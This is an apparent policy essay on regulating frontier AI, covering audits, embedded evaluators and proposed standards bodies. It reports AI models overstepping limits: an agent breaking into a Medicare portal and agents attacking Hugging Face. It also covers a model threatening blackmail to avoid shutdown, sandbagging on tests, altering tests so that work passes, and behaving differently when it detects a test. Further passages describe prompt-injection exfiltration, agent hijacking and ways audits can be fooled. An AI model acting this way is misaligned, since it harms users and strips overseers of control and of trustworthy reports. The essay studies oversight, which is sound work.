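China has shown that a government can regulate generative AI much faster. On 25 November 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They had designed the rules largely to address deepfakes. ChatGPT came out five days after the rules were issued, so they were out of date before they took effect in January 2023.

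China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Seven agencies issued the final version as interim measures in July. It took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft and eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The EU took almost as long just to postpone some of its deadlines.

The Chinese agencies saved time because they did not need a vote in the legislature and could reuse tools from their earlier rules, including security assessments and a register of algorithms. The consultation was short, but it changed the rules. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large language model could honestly do. Under the final version, they had to take steps to improve accuracy, and systems not offered to the public were exempt.

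Some of this speed came from the political system. Companies and citizens in China have little power to challenge a regulator. The measures also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a duty that serves censorship more than safety. Other governments should not want to copy these features, but they could copy the measures' narrow scope and interim status, which made it easier to issue an imperfect rule because everyone expected it to be revised.

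### The case for waiting

Rinehart thinks governments should sometimes leave the gap between law and technology open. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where it means a company's right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company unsure whether to build a factory may do better to wait until it knows more about demand. Regulators have a similar option. If they pass a law now, they give up the chance to write a better one once they know where the problems are. An essay in Lawfare argues that lawmakers are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long.

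*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares lawmaking to investment. A legislature cannot recover the cost of making a law that turns out to be useless. The higher that cost and the more uncertain the law's benefits, the more the legislature can gain by waiting.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule would impose $100 million in unrecoverable costs, and that there is a 50% chance the risk it addresses is real. If the risk is real, the rule is well worth having. Waiting a year would reveal whether the risk is real. It would save $100 million if the risk is imaginary, for an expected saving of $50 million, but would expose people to a year of harm if the risk is real. Waiting is the better choice if that year's harm would be less than $100 million, because a 50% chance of that harm would then amount to less than the expected saving.

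Waiting for more information fails when the harm is irreversible, because all the losses that follow then count against the year's delay. Those losses could be enormous for a pandemic started with AI's help. Waiting also fails if the harm arrives before the information does, or if the information never comes. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* adds that acting can also keep options open, as when a rule protects a natural resource that people may later find new uses for.

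The comparison also depends on how hard a law is to undo. An opinion piece in the National Law Review argues that special interests and legislators' concern for their reputations make laws very difficult to amend or remove once they have passed. But the EU changed the AI Act before its high-risk duties began, so at least the timing of a major AI law is easier to revise than this suggests. Companies still could not recover the money they had already spent on meeting the 2026 deadline. If Callander is right about growing industries, waiting also has a drawback that the comparison with finance leaves out. A legislature's option to regulate weakens if the industry becomes more powerful every year, whereas a company's option to build a factory does not usually weaken as it waits.

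Rinehart argues that American authorities already have over 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products. This is his answer to the objection that AI is too dangerous to wait for. It is a good answer for familiar harms such as fraud or discrimination, but a weaker one for dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, because a recall can only happen after release and most lawsuits only after someone has been hurt.

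Rinehart argues that for risks to humanity's survival, detection matters more than prevention. But detection requires someone to look for the danger, with enough access to find it in time for others to act. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agent's Medicare break-in. A government that waited to regulate for Rinehart's reasons would therefore have good reason to put outside reviewers in place first, since without them it could wait for years and learn very little.

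## What a reviewer checks and the access it needs

How much a government can learn from outside reviewers depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see. They can test a single model, audit the company that built it, or work inside the company and observe its daily operations.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with versions saved before release. It found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it is meant to serve. A model test like this can expose a dangerous ability if the testers look for it, but it provides no information about models they never received or how well the company guards against theft.

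Auditors depend on the company for much of their evidence. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Auditors can find gaps between what a company says and what it does, but they struggle to notice what the company leaves out.

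An evaluator working inside the company can follow training as it happens and ask staff to explain their decisions. This gives the best chance of finding a problem the company has missed, but there is a huge amount of material to review. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

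### How an accurate review can mislead

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for auditing frontier developers. It warns of "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor may find a public chatbot well controlled but not examine an internal tool with wider permissions. The findings may also no longer apply if the company changes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the audit.

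Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when other software links many of its actions together. Auditors can also misjudge security, because a company may protect its public service well but store its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

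Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such reviews and would gain from more demand for them. That is a reason to be careful with the recommendations, but the errors the paper describes are real. For instance, an audit of OpenAI's public models could have missed the internal agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

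### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence each audit supports. The level describes the audit, not the company, so a high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Each level includes the access given at lower levels.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
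|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | A full view inside all models; training data, internal safety messages, any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
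| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspections of buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, spend a limited time attacking the safeguards, and interview a few key employees. They take most of the company's statements on trust. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, a model the company did not mention, or deliberate concealment.

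At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare release checklists with what employees say happened. These checks can expose negligence or cherry-picked results but would probably miss a secret training run, because the auditors assume that their samples are typical and that the company is not trying to deceive them.

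An AAL-3 audit removes most of the need to trust the company. Auditors can look at anything, monitor the company's models automatically and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also track what the company used its chips for (compute accounting), so a large undisclosed training run would show up as computing time the company couldn't account for. A separate oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect the audit itself. A company could still fool the auditors by tampering with the monitoring tools.

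AAL-4 applies when auditors must assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Several teams check the evidence independently, inspect sites without warning and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think this level may be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Even then, auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

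The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Its dates for the two higher levels assumed that large investments would begin soon, and it calls AAL-4 infeasible with the methods then available. The prices are rough estimates, but even several million dollars a year is a small expense for companies that spend billions on computing, so secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost.

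Auditors can ease a company's concerns about secrecy by working on its premises and devices, or by letting only some of the team see the most sensitive material, as companies do when they examine each other's books before a merger. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that watches them can train its next model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that customers do not use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

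### A 30-day review of an imaginary model

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests that developers share frontier models with his proposed standards body up to 30 days before release. He lists what the body should test but leaves the timetable open. Here is how a review might go for Heron, an imaginary model that can browse the web, write software and work on its own for hours.

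During the first three days, the developer gives the reviewers access to the version of Heron it plans to release, two versions saved earlier in training, and one that does not refuse harmful requests. They need the last because if Heron refuses to write an attack program, they cannot tell whether it could have written one. They also receive Heron's written reasoning and a description of its safeguards. The two sides must already have agreed what the reviewers may see, keep and publish, because negotiations could use up the whole month. OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded assessors nine weeks after promising to let them in.

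Three teams run tests at the same time from day 4 to day 17. The cyber team asks Heron to find and exploit flaws in software on an isolated network, first without its safeguards and then with them. The isolation has to work, or Heron could break into real organisations, as other models did in 2026.

The biology team has specialists judge whether Heron's answers would help a novice do something dangerous. It has no time for a months-long laboratory trial like the one in 2025, so it has to infer from written answers what someone could do in a laboratory, which is a serious weakness.

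The agent team gives Heron long tasks in which it could cheat. In one, it must repair a program and could make the repair look successful by altering the test that checks it. The team checks whether Heron alters the test, whether it reports the change afterwards, and whether its written reasoning matches its actions. Hassabis also wants tests for attempts to get around safeguards. He would have the standards body update the tests about every quarter and eventually write its own, keeping these from developers so that they could not train models to pass them.

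On days 18 to 20, the reviewers discuss their findings with the developer. Suppose they have found that instructions hidden in a web page can make Heron send a user's files to a stranger in 12 of 40 attempts. The developer replies that a filter was switched off in some of those attempts, and the reviewers check their records. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions.

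**Fixes (days 21 to 27).** The developer adds a new filter, and the reviewers repeat the attack. They also repeat some earlier tests, because Heron has changed since they ran them. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, it filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. OpenAI's fixes ranged from changing how it enforced its policies to retraining a model. A developer can probably add a filter in a week, but retraining Heron and testing it again would likely delay the release.

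On days 28 to 30, the reviewers publish a report on what they tested, which access the developer refused, and how confident they are. This is at best an AAL-1 audit in Brundage and colleagues' terms. The review is voluntary, so the developer can release Heron on day 31 whatever the report concludes.

### What 30 days leaves out

Heron's developer may have been using it internally for months before the review began. In January 2025, METR argued in the post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk. Reviewers can examine internal models, though. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside the companies.

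A one-month review also misses flaws that take longer to find. The US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent through the text it reads. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet. If CAISI had stopped when it first judged the flaws harmless, they might have stayed in the product.

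Users and other companies will also learn to get more out of Heron by giving it better tools or more time to work. Hassabis's proposal covers part of this problem, since developers would work with the standards body to fix critical vulnerabilities after release, but someone has to find those vulnerabilities first. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

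### The limits of the tests

Some abilities are beyond what current tests can measure, so more time would not solve every problem. METR's time horizons, for example, have a 16-hour limit. To estimate a horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the curve METR chooses to fit. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and did not consider its own time-horizon figures robust.

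Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to make. If METR wanted 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours, timing three people on each would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person, before any model was tested. A reviewer with 30 days would need the tasks ready in advance, and they might soon be too easy for stronger models.

Rare behaviour is hard to measure for a different reason. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is:

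chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. A reviewer who runs 1,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. A company whose agents complete a million tasks a day would have about 100 such incidents daily. Reviewers can improve their odds by choosing situations that tempt the model to misbehave, but those tests don't measure how often it would misbehave in normal use.

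In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Most news coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to make it blackmail someone and had tried repeatedly. The lead author defended the study as a demonstration of what the risks look like. That defence is fair as long as nobody reads the result as a prediction of how often models will blackmail people.

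Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. A model that behaves well in a test might therefore behave differently in real use. Records of real use partly avoid this problem, but reviewers usually need to be inside the company to see them.

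### Embedded evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Amodei wanted them to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

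Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less freedom in private than in public. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch them work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

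Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

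Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval. In September it named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but they had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report.

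OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring system depends on the two agreeing its scope.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried.
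- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access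 or redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but no public authority is guaranteed the full report.

Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. Apollo's researchers can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they have independent evidence for it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

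Employees may hesitate to talk to reviewers even when the rules allow it. CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other employees might reasonably become more cautious.

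On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. METR has wide access to internal systems and staff, but it is barred from seeing the models' design and so lacks the full view that AAL-3 requires. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, though its access is more selective. Transluce's six weeks are closer to AAL-1 in length, though it will see internal safety documents that an AAL-1 audit would mostly not include.

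OpenAI's programme also leaves out a basic part of an audit. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

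## A voluntary standards body whose review later becomes compulsory

OpenAI chose its embedded assessors and negotiated their terms, so nobody can order it to add the check they leave out. Hassabis's standards body would also depend on developers' consent at first, but its review would later become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. He modelled it on FINRA, so FINRA's powers are a rough guide to what it could do once its review is compulsory.

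### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organisation whose members are brokerages, the firms that trade shares and other securities for customers. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Thomas (2026), who proposes a similar body for AI in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

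FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC must approve them before they take effect. The SEC can also add to or delete from them, though it rarely does. Once approved, a rule binds every member with the force of law.

If FINRA's examiners find that a brokerage has overcharged its customers, FINRA can bring a case against the firm and fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If it refuses to cooperate, it risks expulsion and the loss of most of its business.

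FINRA, which oversees brokers, mostly checks how firms behave, whereas Hassabis's body would also judge AI products before launch. FINRA also has thousands of members and could lose one without much difficulty, but a frontier AI body would have only a handful and would rely on each of them for money and models.

### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July 2026, while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He had left that job by early August. His standards body would begin by choosing a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would update the benchmarks regularly, so the definition would stay current longer than one based on a fixed amount of training compute.

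Frontier Labs would be encouraged to publish technical details of their models, keep their systems secure, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. Developers of weaker models, such as most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Hassabis expects companies to want the label. "I think that's a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have," he said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. That is plausible while the label places few burdens on developers. Once it could keep a model off the market, some might prefer a score just below the threshold, and a model can underperform on purpose.

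The labs would then share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. This sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over a model two days before launch would technically have taken part. The body would consult the labs on its quarterly test updates at first, and later write secret tests of its own.

Finally, once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before release in the US market. The requirement would apply to foreign models and to open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

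In the voluntary phase, a company that declined review would give up only some prestige. A company whose model did badly could release it anyway, and customers might never find out, because the essay includes no provision for publishing the results. In the compulsory phase, a company could not sell a failed model in the United States but could apparently still use it internally, as OpenAI was doing with the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

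### What "effective and robust" could mean

The proposal depends on when voluntary review becomes compulsory, but Hassabis does not say how to measure whether a protocol is "effective and robust" or who would decide. The two words suggest different tests. An effective protocol would catch dangerous models without blocking many harmless ones, and a robust one would keep working when a developer tried to cheat.

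The body could measure its reviewers' effectiveness by hiding known flaws in practice models and counting how many they found. If they found 18 out of 20, their measured success rate would be 90%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. More trials would narrow the range but would still show little about how well reviewers find flaws that nobody had thought to plant. A clean record after release would be weaker evidence, since a model that harmed nobody might have been harmless without review.

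The protocol's robustness to cheating is harder to show while review is voluntary. Developers have little reason to cheat when nothing depends on the result, but they would have a strong one if failure kept a product off the American market. The first determined attempt to cheat might therefore come only after the protocol had become law. The body could prepare by hiring a team to try to get a dangerous model past its own reviewers.

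Leaving the exact measure open for now may be sensible, because nobody knows what success rate reviewers can achieve. Without a decision-maker or a deadline, however, companies could ask every year for another year of evidence. Hassabis writes that formalisation could follow "quickly" once the protocol works. But Thomas considers legislation essential for making membership mandatory and the rules binding, and even California's relatively fast law on private verifiers took about a year and a half.

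### Google's and Thomas's versions

Google proposed a similar body a month before Hassabis did. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) and cites a Lawfare article from that spring in which Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Thomas then published a fuller design on 30 July. All three proposals share FINRA's basic structure but differ in what the body would check first and who would control its board.

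| | Hassabis | Google | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose models pass benchmark thresholds | Developers of models trained with 10^26 operations, until a test of capabilities replaces this | The same starting threshold, which the supervising agency updates |
| First stage | Voluntary tests before release | Yearly audits of whether a developer follows its own safety framework | Voluntary guidelines, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts |
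| Later stage | Models must pass tests before US release | Audits against the body's own standards | Models must pass tests before release or internal use |
| Board | Independent majority, according to Axios | Independent and industry members, with no stated majority | Independent members outnumber industry by two or three |
| Supervisor | Federal, not named | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | A new agency in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI |

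Google would start with what it calls procedural audits. Most frontier developers already publish a safety framework, which describes the risks they look for and what they will do at each level of risk. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether a developer had followed its framework, and the developer would have to attest that it had before releasing a substantially new model. These audits could start soon because they don't depend on agreed technical standards. Waiting for such standards delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

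Their weakness is that a developer can pass by keeping weak promises. Google also wants auditors to work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards (technical summaries that developers publish with their models). An auditor limited to these would learn little that isn't already public. Companies could propose fixes before a report became final, and the final report would go to the FARO in confidence. Google lists no penalty for a company that fails an audit, though it describes bodies of this type as writing and enforcing binding rules.

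Thomas pays much more attention to what could go wrong inside the organisation. He wants member companies to elect the industry's board members, because guaranteeing each company a seat would make it easier for one to push rules that suit itself. New independent members would need the support of both the industry members and the existing independent ones. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years so that a new president could not replace them all. The first independent members would have to be chosen differently, either named in the statute or picked by a selection committee.

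He also expects that, without outside pressure, the organisation would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. Existing regulators offer two partial remedies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that sets standards for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular subject, but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can change an organisation's rules itself. Thomas would combine these powers, so the supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response fell short.

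For example, after a case like the Medicare break-in, the supervisor might give the organisation 90 days to propose a rule on how closely companies must monitor their internal agents. If the proposal still let companies wait weeks to review their logs, the supervisor could impose a stricter rule, though it would have to give reasons and the courts could review disputes. Companies would usually rather write a rule themselves than have an agency do it, so the threat alone might produce an adequate proposal. But the threat works only if the supervisor has people who can write a good rule, and governments struggle to hire them.

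Under Thomas's plan, a company that broke a rule would normally negotiate a remedy with the organisation's enforcement staff, who would be separate from the people designing the tests. If they could not agree, the case would go to formal adjudication, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and then a federal court. The organisation would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use.

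Thomas thinks members would support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. This would work for rules that cost some companies more than others, but less well for a rule that every member found expensive, since all of them would gain from ignoring it. The supervisor's power to act alone is more important for such a rule.

Thomas also gives a more complete answer on foreign models than Hassabis does. Hassabis wants the same rules for every country's models but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out. Thomas would put the duty on companies in the United States. Cloud providers could not offer a foreign model unless the organisation had certified it, and businesses would have to choose open-weight models from a register of cleared ones. Individuals could still get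 around these rules, but Thomas expects them to cover most business use, where he thinks much of the risk lies.

### The June order and the Fable 5 restrictions

The Trump administration had already started its own voluntary review. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is dated 2 June, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported it the same day. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) implies a date of 1 June, but the date on the order is better evidence. The administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

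The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models. The government would have a model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners", a selected group with early access. This review would come earlier than the one Hassabis later proposed. It would also be narrower, because the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only because of its biological knowledge would not qualify.

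The order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it left the government's other powers in place. Later in June the Commerce Department used one of them to impose export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure, Axios reports. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July, after more negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

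Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. CAISI's voluntary testing does not seem to have protected Anthropic. OpenAI's response suggests that the threat of a sudden ban can make companies cooperate. But a developer cannot prepare for a test without knowing what counts as failing, and officials who can impose a ban without set rules can also lift it at their discretion.

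The administration presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August and kept it secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gathered some of the terms from people familiar with the framework and from other reports. It reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Officials from several parts of the administration would review them, and the developer's own staff would have limited access during the review, which could reduce the risk from internal use, but only until the review ends.

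A company that declines faces no known penalty under the framework, but it may lose business if customers start to prefer models with the government's approval. Companies that release open-weight models worry about this most, because the framework appears to exclude their models and they don't know whether they could submit them. The apparent exclusion also covers Chinese open-weight models, which concern Washington more than any others.

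Nolan quotes critics from opposite sides of the debate over regulation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objected that a rulebook only companies can read doesn't work. Both complaints follow from the secrecy, because outsiders who don't know the terms can't tell whether a company took part freely or whether its model passed.

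### From a federal plan to the companies' own body

According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported on 17 July, three days after Hassabis's essay, that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the SEC, and Silicon Valley and Wall Street would help set the standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies wanted an end to improvised restrictions.

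President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC's role would be. Thomas notes that the SEC has more experience than anyone in supervising such bodies but cannot judge whether a model poses a cyber or biological threat. The plan's rules were never published, so it is unknown what would happen to a company that failed a test.

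Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Hassabis's version, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussions. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order to create a supervised body did not win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

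OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

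The authority would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out safety promises they had already made. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some thought the government's testing centre had too few resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted to add further tests. The planners were considering several prominent people to lead the authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

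This plan keeps FINRA's industry funding and expertise but drops the features that give FINRA its power. No law would require a developer to join, no agency would approve the rules or step in if they were too weak, and the planners have not set out how the authority would enforce them. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. A company that declined to join would therefore lose nothing definite. The authority could expel a member that failed, but expelling one of its three founders would badly weaken the authority and free that company from its rules.

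A voluntary authority would also lack legal protection that a statute could provide. Thomas wants an antitrust exemption for companies that coordinate on safety, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can look like collusion. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel". Without an exemption, publishing standards would be less legally risky for the authority than asking its members to delay a model together.

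The authority could still be useful. Its incident rules could shorten delays like OpenAI's in reporting the Medicare breach, and certified auditors would be ready if a legislature later made audits compulsory. Its standards could also gain force through the courts, as Marchant describes for soft law. These benefits depend on strict standards, but the companies that must meet the standards would also write them.

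### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on the authority, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had opposed a new regulator, were willing to sign this. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
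2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies often organise their risk management this way, so the AI companies know what such a system looks like. The third layer also makes outside review more regular than a one-off test before launch. But each company chooses its own auditor, the accord has no rules on the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and nobody is required to publish the results.

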